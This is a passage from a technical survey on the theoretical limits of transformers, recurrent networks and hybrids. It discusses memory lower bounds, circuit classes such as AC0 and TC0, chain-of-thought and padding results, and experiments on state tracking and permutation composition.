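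For brackets, the hard split gives Alice the odd positions and Bob the even ones. In `()[][]()`, Alice has `([[(` and Bob has `)]])`. The string balances only if the two lists match, which is the Equality task again. Strings of this form already require about n/2 bits, and Bhattamishra and colleagues raise this to n − 1 by also using strings nested two deep. A one-layer transformer therefore needs

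mH ≥ (n − 1) / (3(b + log n)).

An RNN avoids this because it reads the string in order and only has to remember the open brackets. If at most two are open at once, there are seven possible lists of open brackets. An error state brings the total to eight states, which fit in three bits.

The Equality bound applies only to networks that never make a mistake. An RNN could choose a random weight for each pair of matching positions, add the weighted bits of the first half, and subtract those of the second. The total is always zero if the halves are equal and almost never zero if they differ, and storing it takes only O(log n) bits. Allowing occasional mistakes gives no comparable memory saving for Index.

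Trained networks fail at lengths far below these bounds. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, one-layer transformers of width 64 did lookups almost perfectly in lists of up to 400 symbols, while recurrent models with up to six layers and states of up to 256 numbers got worse beyond 100 symbols. Yet 256 numbers hold 4,096 bits even at 16-bit precision, and 200 symbols from the 64-letter alphabet take only 1,200. On brackets, a one-layer transformer of width 256 struggled beyond length 100, while LSTMs, Mamba and two-layer transformers of width 64 were nearly perfect up to 400. At that length and 32-bit precision, the formula requires only mH ≥ 4. The experiments agree with the theory about which architecture does better on each task, but lack of capacity, as the theorems measure it, cannot explain the failures.

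### How the bounds change with depth

Small two-layer transformers can recognise correctly matched brackets when the nesting depth is bounded, so a second layer removes the transformer's disadvantage on this task. Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that arguments based on splitting the input between two people cannot prove comparable lower bounds for two-layer transformers.

A different task, function composition, does give bounds for deeper transformers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot compose two functions if their domain has more elements than the layer has parameters. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend this to L functions and L layers. The input contains a table for each function, followed by a query, and each function's output helps select the entry to read in the next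 table. For any fixed L, the task is in AC0, because a circuit can perform L lookups in a row.

The tables appear in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. Under a causal mask, its tokens cannot see any of the earlier results. Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer transformer with H heads of dimension d fails if

H·d·b ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

while L + 1 layers can solve the task with a size that is only a power of log n. The proof does not assume that TC0 differs from NC1. However, the exponent is already 1/256 for two layers, so the right-hand side does not reach even 64 until the input has 2^1,536 tokens.

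The proof depends on the mask. Without the mask, about log L layers are enough for this task. Chen and colleagues explain that proving a polynomial size bound for unmasked transformers would require a breakthrough in lower bounds for threshold circuits.

### How briefly a network can describe a language

In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) compare how many bits it takes to write down the smallest network for a given language, whereas memory bounds compare the sizes of states and layers. Their transformers use unique hard attention with masks and no position encodings. The results hold at fixed precision, so the languages are all star-free and in AC0.

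The proof uses strings that spell out a very long count. For example, a four-bit counter can be written as rows of four cells, each with a two-bit address. The first two rows are

00:0 01:0 10:0 11:0
00:0 01:0 10:0 11:1

and the string continues until the counter reads 1111, after 16 rows. A transformer can check each cell by looking at two others: the cell just before it, and the most recent cell with the same address, which is directly above it. (Each cell also needs a mark for whether a carry passes through it.) Bergsträßer and colleagues obtain such a counter from a Turing machine whose steps become rows of tiles, and their transformer makes these two comparisons on the tiles.

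With k-bit addresses, each row has 2^k cells and the count takes 2^(2^k) rows. At k = 5, that is 32 cells per row and about 4.3 billion rows. But the transformer only has to compare k-bit addresses, so its size is polynomial in k. If a finite automaton accepts any string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states. Every string in this language has more than 2^(2^k) symbols, so an automaton for it needs more than 2^(2^k) states, and an RNN needs at least 2^k bits of memory. At k = 20, that is about a million bits, roughly enough to store the previous row.

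Transformers can therefore be exponentially more succinct than RNNs and doubly exponentially more succinct than automata. Bergsträßer and colleagues count each bit of an RNN's precision towards its size, so a precision of 1,000 bits adds 1,000 rather than the ten bits needed to write that number down. Otherwise an RNN with a short description could have an enormous memory. Succinctness also makes transformers hard to analyse. Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts at least one string is complete for exponential space, whereas the same problem for a finite automaton takes polynomial time.

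The result concerns specially built languages and doesn't extend directly to softmax transformers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study softmax transformers with fixed precision both inside and outside attention. One layer with b bits of precision can require a string to contain at least 2^b copies of a letter, but an RNN can also count that far with b bits. They also prove that if such a transformer accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. The length of the shortest accepted string therefore can't be used to show that these transformers are exponentially more succinct than RNNs.

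### Costs compared

| Task | In AC0? | Cost for attention | Cost for recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, with the position last | yes | one layer of width about log n | n bits of state |
| Equality | yes | two layers of width about log n; one layer needs width about n/log n | n/2 bits of state |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | yes | two small layers; one layer needs width about n/log n | 3 bits of state |
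| Counter with k-bit addresses | yes | size polynomial in k, with unique hard attention | at least 2^k bits of state |
| Parity | no | impossible at constant precision if every addition rounds | 1 bit of state |

The one-layer widths assume a constant number of heads and logarithmic precision. A large enough network can always meet the requirements in the first three rows, whereas the Parity limit for transformers holds even at polynomial width. An RNN with n bits of state can store the entire input and compute the answer in its output function, which the lower bounds allow to be arbitrary. Memory arguments therefore can never prove that an RNN needs more than about n bits of state to handle n input bits, but they depend on no unproven conjecture, apply to any update rule, and can separate architectures on tasks that are easy for circuits.

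### Combining attention with recurrence

A hybrid model can look items up with its attention layers and track a changing state with its recurrent layers. Merrill and colleagues prove that, by doing both, it can solve a task that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The input is a string of bits, five pointers into it, and a series of swaps of the pointers. The output is the bit that the first pointer points to after the swaps. For example, suppose the bits are 0110 and the pointers are 4, 2, 1, 3, 1. Swapping the first and fourth pointers puts 3 first, and the third bit is 1, so the output is 1.

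An RNN cannot solve this task unless its memory grows in proportion to the number of bits, because the task includes Index. A transformer cannot solve it if TC0 and NC1 differ, because the swaps can encode the S5 word problem. A hybrid can apply the swaps with recurrent layers and then fetch the bit with attention, or fetch all five bits first and then swap them. One switch between layer types is therefore enough, in either order. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether alternating more often adds expressive power.

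They also prove that hybrids with polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in NC1. Attention layers translate the problem into a sequence of swaps of five objects, and a recurrent layer composes them. Padded transformers without recurrence can solve only problems in TC0.

For other tasks, the order of the layers matters. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose attention layer has a window of m tokens. The input is a short list, a position in that list and a long run of zeros, and the model must return the item at that position when it reaches the end. If attention comes first, it can fetch the item while the list is still in its window, and the recurrent layer then carries about log m bits to the end. If the recurrent layer comes first, it must carry about m bits, because the list has left the window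 by the time attention reads the last token. They also prove that every ordering has some task on which it needs fewer resources than any other ordering with the same number of layers.

Recurrent layers cannot replace attention layers in general. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) returns to the task of composing L functions, which small transformers with L + 1 attention layers can do. It proves that small hybrids with L − 1 attention layers cannot, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each attention layer. For two functions, a small hybrid with one attention layer fails even with 4,096 recurrent layers after it. Like the bound of Chen and colleagues, this one applies only to astronomically long inputs.

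Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, prove a stronger bound for hybrids with one attention layer. To compose two functions on n values, the product of the width, the precision, and one more than the number of later recurrent layers must be at least of order √n. The final token can look up the second function's value, but it then needs another lookup in the first function's table after the attention layer has finished. For a million values, √n is 1,000, while a layer with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits holds 65,536 bits, so this bound doesn't constrain models of ordinary size either.

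Eitan and colleagues' remedy lets later layers follow a chain through the keys and values stored by the attention layer. The chain goes from the final token to the tokens it attended to, and from those to the tokens they attended to. With m such steps, a block of constant width and depth and logarithmic precision can compose m functions. Composing m + 1 functions with m steps again requires size at least of order n^(1/(m+1)).

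## When models get more steps: padding, chain of thought and growing depth

The AC0 and TC0 bounds describe a single forward pass, in which a model reads its input and produces one token. A deployed model can do more computation by processing blank tokens along with the input, writing intermediate tokens and reading them back, or repeating its layers more times on longer inputs. Whether the bounds still hold depends on whether this extra computation happens in parallel or in sequence.

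### Blank tokens

Suppose a transformer has to decide whether a graph with n nodes contains a triangle. If n³ blank tokens follow the input, each can stand for one triple of nodes, fetch the triple's three entries from the table of edges, and check that all three edges exist. One more layer checks whether any triple passed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) generalise this idea in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. With n^k blank tokens, a transformer with average hard attention can evaluate any first-order formula with k variables that range over positions, even one that takes majority votes, because each blank token can hold one assignment of the variables.

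Blank padding tokens pass through the same layers as the rest of the input, so the circuit's depth stays constant and its size stays polynomial. Padding therefore can't take a transformer beyond the class its precision allows, either AC0 or TC0. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a language model did no better when it wrote a row of dots before answering than when it answered immediately.

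### Written tokens

A chain of T written tokens gives the model T passes in a row.

A model whose single pass is in AC0 stays in AC0 if it writes only about log n tokens before answering. Li and colleagues prove this with a circuit that tries every possible chain of tokens at once. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, and 20 binary tokens can form about a million chains. For each chain, the circuit holds 21 copies of the one-pass circuit. Twenty of them check in parallel that the model would have written each token after the ones before it, and the last copy computes the answer. Only one chain passes every check, and an OR gate outputs its answer. The depth grows by a constant and the size by a factor of about 21n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the factor is about n^17, which is still polynomial. The same argument shows that transformers of logarithmic precision stay in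 TC0 with about log n tokens, as Merrill and Sabharwal show in their paper on logarithmic depth.

Longer chains are far more powerful. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with constant precision and width proportional to log n can write T tokens to compute any function that a circuit of T gates computes. Each token is the value of one gate. The position encoding at each place gives the next gate's type and the indices of its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, and the feedforward step applies the gate.

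For example, take a circuit that accepts three bits if x₃ is 1 and x₁ and x₂ are not both 1. Its gates are

gate 4 = x₁ ∧ x₂,  gate 5 = ¬(gate 4),  gate 6 = x₃ ∧ gate 5.

On the input 101, the transformer writes three tokens:

| Last position so far | Instruction stored there | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | AND of 1 and 2 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | NOT of 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | AND of 3 and 5 | 1, 1 | 1 |

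The last token is the answer. Each pass carries out only one instruction, so a constant number of layers is enough for a circuit of any depth. The width has to grow with log n only so that the encodings can identify all the gates.

With polynomially many tokens, these transformers compute exactly the functions in P/poly, the class of all functions with polynomial-size circuits of any depth. P/poly contains P, but because it is nonuniform it also contains undecidable languages. According to Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal established a more realistic version, in which a linear number of tokens is enough to simulate any finite automaton and polynomially many give the power of P. Transformers with unique hard attention stay inside AC0 in a single pass, but with a chain of unlimited length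 they can recognise every language whose members a computer program can list, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta.

### How long a chain Parity needs

A model can compute Parity by writing the running parity after each bit, which takes n tokens. A model with constant precision and polynomial width can use fewer. Li and colleagues show that each token it writes can be the output of any AC0 circuit, and such a circuit can compute the parity of (log n)^k bits for any fixed k. With k = 2, each token can cover about 400 bits of a million-bit input, so the model needs about 2,500 tokens.

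Much shorter chains are impossible. Suppose T binary tokens were enough. A circuit could then guess the chain by flipping T coins and check all of its tokens in parallel. If the guess passed, the circuit would output the model's answer, and otherwise the result of another coin flip. It would be right with probability

1/2 + 2^(−T)/2.

Håstad later proved that AC0 circuits can agree with Parity on at most a fraction 1/2 + 2^(−n/polylog n) of the inputs, where polylog n is a power of log n. The chain's length T must therefore be at least about n/polylog n, so it has to grow almost in proportion to the input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound for a related purpose.

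This gain from written tokens does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but the bound is weak at practical lengths. For a circuit of depth 5 and size n³, the power of log n in the bound is about 13 million when n is a million, so the bound does not require even one token.

### More layers for longer inputs

Extra layers can do more than the same number of written tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries about 17 bits to the next pass, whereas a layer passes on the full vectors at every position. A circuit can't try every possible value of those vectors, so the argument that a transformer writing log n tokens stays within TC0 doesn't apply to one with log n layers.

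Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for regular languages assumes different layers for each input length, but they also give a version with one fixed set of weights. A block of eight layers runs ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, merging neighbouring stretches of the input in pairs, and nine more layers finish the computation. A million-token input passes through 169 layers, but the model stores only 17. Most of the block's eight layers work out which positions to merge in each round, which requires dividing position numbers. A transformer can do this division in seven layers.

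Logarithmic depth also solves graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. Let B_r(i, j) mean that some path of at most 2^r edges leads from i to j. Then

B_{r+1}(i, j) = OR over all k of (B_r(i, k) ∧ B_r(k, j)).

For the edges 1→3, 3→4 and 4→6, the first round adds the connections 1→4 and 3→6, and the second adds 1→6. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each round takes two layers, and n³ blank tokens check all the triples (i, k, j) in parallel. The transformer needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers in total, which is 32 for 128 nodes and 80 for 2.1 billion. The number of blank tokens becomes impractical much sooner than the number of layers, since a graph of 128 nodes needs two million tokens and one of 2.1 billion nodes would need about 10^28.

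Connectivity in directed graphs is complete for NL, the class of problems that an algorithm with logarithmic memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. Fixed-depth transformers therefore cannot solve this problem unless TC0 contains NL, which hardly anyone expects.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows which problems transformers can solve when they have polynomially many blank tokens and repeat a block of layers about (log n)^d times, for d of 1 or more. At constant precision, they solve exactly the problems in AC^d, the class solvable by polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with unlimited fan-in and depth proportional to (log n)^d. At logarithmic precision, they solve exactly the problems in TC^d, which is defined the same way but also allows majority gates. The transformer simulates a circuit by evaluating, in each repetition, every gate whose inputs have already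 been computed.

Precision matters less once the depth can grow. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, but no one has proved that AC1 is smaller than TC1. AC1 also contains NC1, so a constant-precision transformer can solve Parity, Majority and the S5 word problem in log n rounds. Its position encodings must supply quotients and remainders that it could not compute itself.

Together the classes AC^d form NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve in polylogarithmic time with polynomially many processors. If NC differs from P, as most researchers believe, a transformer cannot evaluate an arbitrary circuit given as input with any polylogarithmic number of these rounds. A transformer with a chain of thought can, but only by working through the gates one at a time.

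### Limited windows and unlimited steps

A fixed window is much less of a limit for a model that can write tokens, because it can copy information forward. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, study transformers with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision, in which each new token depends only on the last s(n) tokens. The chain may be as long as necessary. If s(n) is at least n, then

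WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)],

which means that these transformers solve exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve with memory proportional to s(n).

An algorithm can simulate the transformer because it only has to store the latest s(n) tokens and some workspace. To simulate an algorithm, the transformer uses its window as a queue. Each token contains a symbol and a state. A single attention head reads the symbol from the oldest token in the window, and the newest token supplies the state. The feedforward step looks up the rule for this pair and produces the next token, and the oldest token drops out of the window.

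To compute the parity of 1011, the model starts with the four tokens in its window and the state "even". It reads 1, 0, 1 and 1 in turn, and after each token it writes a blank with the new state, which is odd, odd, even and then odd. The window then contains only blanks, and the last state, odd, is the answer.

General programs run slowly this way, since moving one step back in memory can take a full rotation of the queue. Simulating t steps with s cells of memory takes on the order of t·s tokens, or about a trillion for a million steps and a million cells. But the window grows only with the memory a problem requires, not with the running time. A polynomial window is enough for every problem in PSPACE, including Sokoban puzzles whose solutions may be exponentially long.

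Only the position encoding changes with the window length, because it has to mark the oldest token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) builds on this queue. In its construction, the model can carry out each step of the queue machine either by writing a token or by repeating a block of layers.

### Recurrent networks that write tokens

A transformer can use the tokens it writes as memory because attention can return to any of them. An RNN can access its earlier tokens only through its state, so writing gives it more steps but no more memory. At constant precision it remains a finite automaton, however many tokens it writes. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is still a finite automaton when given an external tool with a fixed, finite memory, but that a single unlimited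 tape it can read, write and move along makes it as powerful as any computer.

*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that a chain of thought lets RNNs with about log n bits of state solve more problems, if P/poly does not contain all of PSPACE. Each token the network writes allows another update to its state, which serves as working memory for the longer computation.

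Chain of thought does not help an RNN with Index. Once the RNN has read the list, every token it writes depends only on its state and the question, so the tokens add no new information about the list. The state still needs about n bits, however long the chain is.

Wen and colleagues find the same obstacle in deciding whether a graph is a tree, a task that doesn't look like retrieval. For example, the bits 0101 can be turned into a graph by connecting each of nodes 1 to 4 to node 5 if its bit is 0 and to node 6 if it is 1. This gives two separate clusters, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. An extra edge between nodes 2 and 3 joins the clusters into a tree because the second and third bits differ. If those bits were equal, the edge would close a loop instead. An RNN that reads the extra edge last must therefore store enough to compare any two neighbouring bits, which takes about n bits of memory. A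 transformer of constant size can solve the task by writing out a walk through the graph, which takes a number of tokens proportional to n. Adding one attention layer to the end of an RNN also removes the obstacle, and with a chain of thought the combined model can solve every problem in P.

The effect of extra tokens on an RNN also depends on when it writes them. Zubić and colleagues' paper on state-space models shows that tokens written after the input leave the paper's lower bounds for composing functions unchanged. If the model can write between input tokens, a single layer with about log N bits of state can compose any number of functions on N values, using one extra token per input token. The model is then as powerful as a general one-pass algorithm with the same memory. Index still requires n bits of state, because the one-pass algorithm needs that much memory too. The construction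 allows vectors as extra tokens and very general updates, so it may not carry over to Mamba.

### Which tasks need the written steps

He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on random inputs. These circuits are AC0 for models with constant precision and TC0 for models with logarithmic precision. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain of thought with filler, only a constant number of passes remains, so the model's accuracy on long enough inputs cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

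Without a chain of thought, a model can solve index and bounded bracket matching with perfect accuracy. It can do the same for parity at logarithmic precision, but at constant precision its best possible accuracy is barely above 1/2. A harder problem is to compose a random sequence drawn from the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Assuming a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1, the best possible accuracy on this problem at logarithmic precision is barely above 1/60. Other problems may be hard only on rare inputs, and a model without a chain can still solve those problems correctly nearly all the time.

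Small transformers matched the predictions for the 60 rearrangements. Models that He and colleagues trained to write every intermediate result solved sequences of up to 128 elements perfectly. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced those results, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing.

Other results reflect training more than the ceiling. Models that wrote every second result or fewer stayed at chance, although a single pass can combine several elements. On another group of 60 elements, where the ceiling is 100 percent, models without a chain reached only 25 percent at length 128.

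The ceiling is also a poor explanation for failures on short inputs. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, solved 62 percent of the four-element problems with a chain of thought and at most 3 percent without one. But there are only about 13 million possible four-element sequences, which a lookup table could cover, and He and colleagues' own four-layer transformers tracked about 30 elements in one pass.

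On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. This loss shows how much these models rely on their chains, but it doesn't show that the problems require one, because no one knows the highest accuracy possible on such a benchmark.

### The AC0 bound and deployed reasoning models

The AC0 bound limits the computation behind each token a transformer produces. It applies in full to models that answer at once, such as one-pass classifiers. For long enough inputs, it also applies to a model that reasons within a fixed budget, such as 2,048 tokens, because a constant number of constant-depth passes is still a constant-depth computation. The final answer can escape the bound only if the number of reasoning tokens grows with the input.

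The bound also doesn't prevent a single pass from checking a long chain. If each step follows from the previous one by a simple rule, as running parities do, a constant-depth circuit can check all the steps at once. He et al. point out that this check fails when a chain leaves out steps that require sequential work, so a one-pass grader could not verify an answer given without its steps if it could not solve the problem itself.

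The choice between constant and logarithmic precision also matters less for a model that can write intermediate tokens. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve every problem in P/poly at either precision, and precision mainly affects how many tokens they need. Parity, for example, requires no intermediate tokens at logarithmic precision but almost as many as there are input bits at constant precision.

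## Experiments: what trained models do on these tasks

A failed training run may be due to the architecture or to the training. Experiments are therefore more informative about an architecture's limits when they vary its depth, or when they include a control task that looks just as hard but that the architecture can solve in theory.

### Composing permutations

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues tested whether models need more layers to compose longer sequences of permutations. They trained models on A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, meaning those that take an even number of swaps. Its word problem is complete for NC1, as is that of the group of all 120 permutations. Two control groups also have 60 elements. One is addition modulo 60, and the other, A4 × Z5, combines the 12 even permutations of four objects with addition modulo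 5. All three tasks therefore have the same vocabulary and number of states, and differ only in the rule for combining elements.

The models had to give the running result after every token. In addition modulo 60, for example, the input 50, 20, 5 has the labels 50, 10, 15. Labels at every step make the task as easy as possible to learn. For each sequence length, Merrill and colleagues looked for the fewest layers a model needed to get more than 90 percent of test sequences entirely right.

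A one-layer RNN was enough for all three groups at every length tested. So was one layer of a modified S4, a linear RNN whose matrix can depend on the current token and need not be diagonal. Transformers, standard S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the A5 sequences grew longer, as expected if TC0 and NC1 differ.

But the same three architectures also needed more layers for longer sequences from A4 × Z5, whose word problem is in TC0. The growth on A5 is therefore weak evidence for the TC0 limit. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures may be unable to express the A4 × Z5 task, or that training may fail to find a constant-depth solution. For transformers, an earlier theorem supports the second explanation. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a constant number of layers can simulate any automaton built from resets and modular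 counters, which covers A4 × Z5. However, their construction needs feedforward layers whose width grows with input length, so limited width could still be part of the reason.

Merrill and colleagues report the growth in depth only for the two non-commutative groups, those in which the order of the elements matters. The boundary in training therefore fell between commutative and non-commutative groups, which matches neither the edge of AC0 nor the edge of TC0. Addition modulo 60 is commutative but already outside AC0, because it computes Parity when every input is 0 or 30.

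Transformers, S4 and Mamba share the TC0 bound, but in the experiment on both non-commutative groups, transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba, and often more.

### Graph paths and matrix products

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill and colleagues kept the depth fixed and tested longer inputs. They compared a nonlinear RNN, a transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, each with two layers of width 256. They trained the models on 70,000 examples of sizes 1 to 100, then tested each model on 10,000 examples from each of three size ranges: 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300.

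The first task was the L-complete problem of following a path through a graph with sorted edges. All five models did well on the graph sizes they had trained on. On larger graphs, the nonlinear RNN stayed nearly perfect and the other four got substantially worse. Merrill and colleagues think this agrees with their theory, in which only the nonlinear RNN can solve the problem unless L has unexpectedly shallow circuits.

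However, the test graphs are a much easier special case. To make one, the researchers divide the numbered nodes into two groups and link each node to the next one in its group. This gives two separate paths, and the model must say whether the first and last nodes lie on the same one. Nodes i and i + 1 are in the same group exactly when an edge joins them, so the first and last nodes share a path exactly when the number of consecutive pairs without an edge is even.

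One example is a graph with nodes 0 to 5 and the edges 0→1, 1→4, 2→3 and 4→5. The number of missing edges (1→2 and 3→4) is even, and the path 0→1→4→5 leads from 0 to 5.

On these graphs, the task amounts to computing Parity, which a TC0 circuit can do, so the L-completeness of the general problem cannot explain why the other models failed. Mamba more likely failed because it cannot compute Parity at finite precision, which the original form of DeltaNet cannot do either. The experiment does show that the nonlinear RNN learned a rule that works on graphs three times as large.

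The second task was to multiply a sequence of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. In one version, the model had to output one entry of the running product, modulo a fixed prime, after each matrix. In the other, it had to output only at the end whether the top left entry of the exact product was zero.

| Model | Modulo a prime | Exact integers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear RNN, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | near-perfect up to 100 matrices, moderately worse beyond | perfect or near-perfect at all lengths |
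| Mamba | poor at all lengths | well below the top three, though better on longer sequences |
| Transformer | poor at all lengths | drops sharply beyond 100 matrices |

These results fit the theory better, because only the two architectures with a TC0 bound failed. With a fixed modulus there are only finitely many possible products, so a finite automaton can do the task, but it is still NC1-complete.

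Even so, the circuit bounds don't imply that a two-layer transformer must fail within its training lengths. The experiment also has no control like A4 × Z5, where order matters but the task is still in TC0. Transformers had trouble with that kind of task too, so their failure on matrices may have the same cause.

### A nonlinear layer in a large language model

Nonlinear RNNs are slower to train than linear ones, so it matters whether their extra expressive power is useful on ordinary text. *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a nonlinear RNN whose state is a matrix instead of a vector. It tracks permutations of three objects perfectly, even on sequences longer than the training sequences. That task is outside AC0 but inside TC0, so it doesn't test the harder boundary between TC0 and NC1.

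They also put the new layers into a 7-billion-parameter language model that combines recurrence with attention. Its perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than that of the same kind of model using Gated DeltaNet, a recent linear RNN, although its recurrent state was a third of the size. Replacing a single recurrent layer gave similar gains in accuracy with little loss of training speed. It also raised scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, by up to 8 points.

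Older nonlinear RNNs do badly as language models, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to the networks' small states. In their experiments, nonlinear RNNs with vector states scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on retrieval from real text, which agrees with the memory bounds for Index.

The gains in the large model are harder to interpret. The new layer differs from Gated DeltaNet in more than its nonlinearity, and perplexity could fall even if the model isn't using its ability to track states. The experiment suggests that a few nonlinear layers help without too much extra compute, but it doesn't show that they help by improving state tracking, as circuit theory would predict.

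### Shallow transformers learn shortcuts

Transformers can track state changes much better than the failures above suggest if they train on inputs like those in the test. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata, including Parity, a bracket matcher and the S5 word problem. Each input had 100 symbols, and the training labels gave the automaton's state after every symbol. The models couldn't succeed by memorising inputs, because they trained on at most about a million sequences and even a binary alphabet allows 2¹⁰⁰.

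For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new sequences. Non-commutative groups again needed more layers. Success on S5 doesn't conflict with the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, because logarithmic depth is enough for any automaton and log₂ 100 is only about 7. But training was unstable, and accuracy varied widely between runs and sometimes fell as training continued.

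Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they replace 100 sequential steps with a few layers. One of the automata tracks a walker who moves left or right along a row of squares and stops at the walls. This task is star-free, and they prove that two layers are enough for it, however long the row is. The construction finds the last wall the walker ran into and counts the moves since then. In a trained model, some attention heads focused on the moments when the walker was at a wall, as in the construction. Liu and colleagues don't claim that trained models generally use the solutions from their proofs.

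The shortcuts fail easily when the inputs differ from the training data. For Parity, a transformer might count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd. In a random string of 100 fair bits, the count is almost always between 35 and 65, and fewer than one string in a billion has exactly 80 ones. A model trained on such strings therefore has almost no chance to learn the right answer for 80.

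To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones in the strings. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and the models did worse on counts that were rare in training. An LSTM, which doesn't need to count, made no errors on the same strings.

On strings longer than those in training, too, the LSTM made no mistakes, while the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply. This was partly because they had never seen the later position numbers. Shifting the positions at random during training helped but didn't restore perfect accuracy. Transformers did generalize to longer strings when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out each state and to favour recent tokens, but the number of steps then grows with the input, as in an RNN.

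The number of labels also affected the results. When Liu and colleagues hid more and more of the intermediate states of S5 during training, transformers eventually stopped finding good solutions, while the LSTM continued to perform well. Hiding these labels does not change what a transformer can express, so the transformers' failure must come from learning.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

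In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories, including AC0, with the results of training on 19 tasks. For each theory, they called a task easy if it meets the theory's criterion and hard if it doesn't. For example, Index is easy and Parity is hard by the AC0 criterion.

They ran three experiments:

1. Four-layer transformers of width 256 trained and tested on inputs of the same size, from 8 to 256. The training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples, with five runs for each combination.
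2. Separate transformers with two, four or eight layers trained on sizes 8 to 32, using 8,192 examples. The researchers tested these on sizes up to 256, with nine kinds of position encoding.
3. Five pretrained language models answered without reasoning, after seeing three solved examples. The inputs had sizes from 8 to 128.

For most tasks, accuracy was rescaled so that 0 percent means guessing and 100 percent means perfect. A task counted as easy in practice if at least one model scored 90 percent or more at the largest size. In the second experiment, the same trained model also had to reach 90 percent at all the smaller sizes.

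The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The last row gives the score for simply calling every task hard.

| Theory | What counts as easy | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | regular languages that need no modular counting | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | constant depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
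| TC0 | the same with majority gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | programs that count earlier positions meeting a condition | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | a fixed number of message rounds between small machines | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | a fixed amount of information crossing any split of the input | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than n | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
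| Every task is hard | nothing | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

AC0 does only slightly better than the last row in the first experiment and worse in the other two. The comparison also favors theories that classify many tasks as hard. Only 8 of the 19 tasks meet the star-free criterion, while 17 meet the TC0 and MPC criteria. The language models solved only two of the 17 tasks, and no theory predicts their results better than labeling every task hard.

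These totals combine predictions of failure and predictions of success, and AC0's predictions of failure are much more accurate. In the first experiment, the transformers failed at five of the six tasks outside AC0, all except Majority, but learned only seven of the thirteen tasks inside it. One would expect this pattern from an upper bound, and Altabaa and colleagues found the same tendency across the theories.

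C-RASP best predicts the results of the first two experiments. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting, so it cannot look up an item by its content. Lookup tasks are therefore classified as hard under C-RASP, and small transformers did fail at most of them. But they learned Index and 1-hop induction, which are also classified as hard. In 1-hop induction, the model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and reports the symbol that followed it. For the sequence c a d b a, the answer is d.

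Because C-RASP is restricted to counting, it needs very large programs for some lookup tasks. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for a family of tasks with keys of m bits, a C-RASP program needs size of order 2^m/m, while a single softmax head needs only width proportional to m. They also trained transformers in which every head weights all visible positions equally, as in C-RASP, and these did much worse on many tasks. So the theory with the best score leaves out something that real transformers use.

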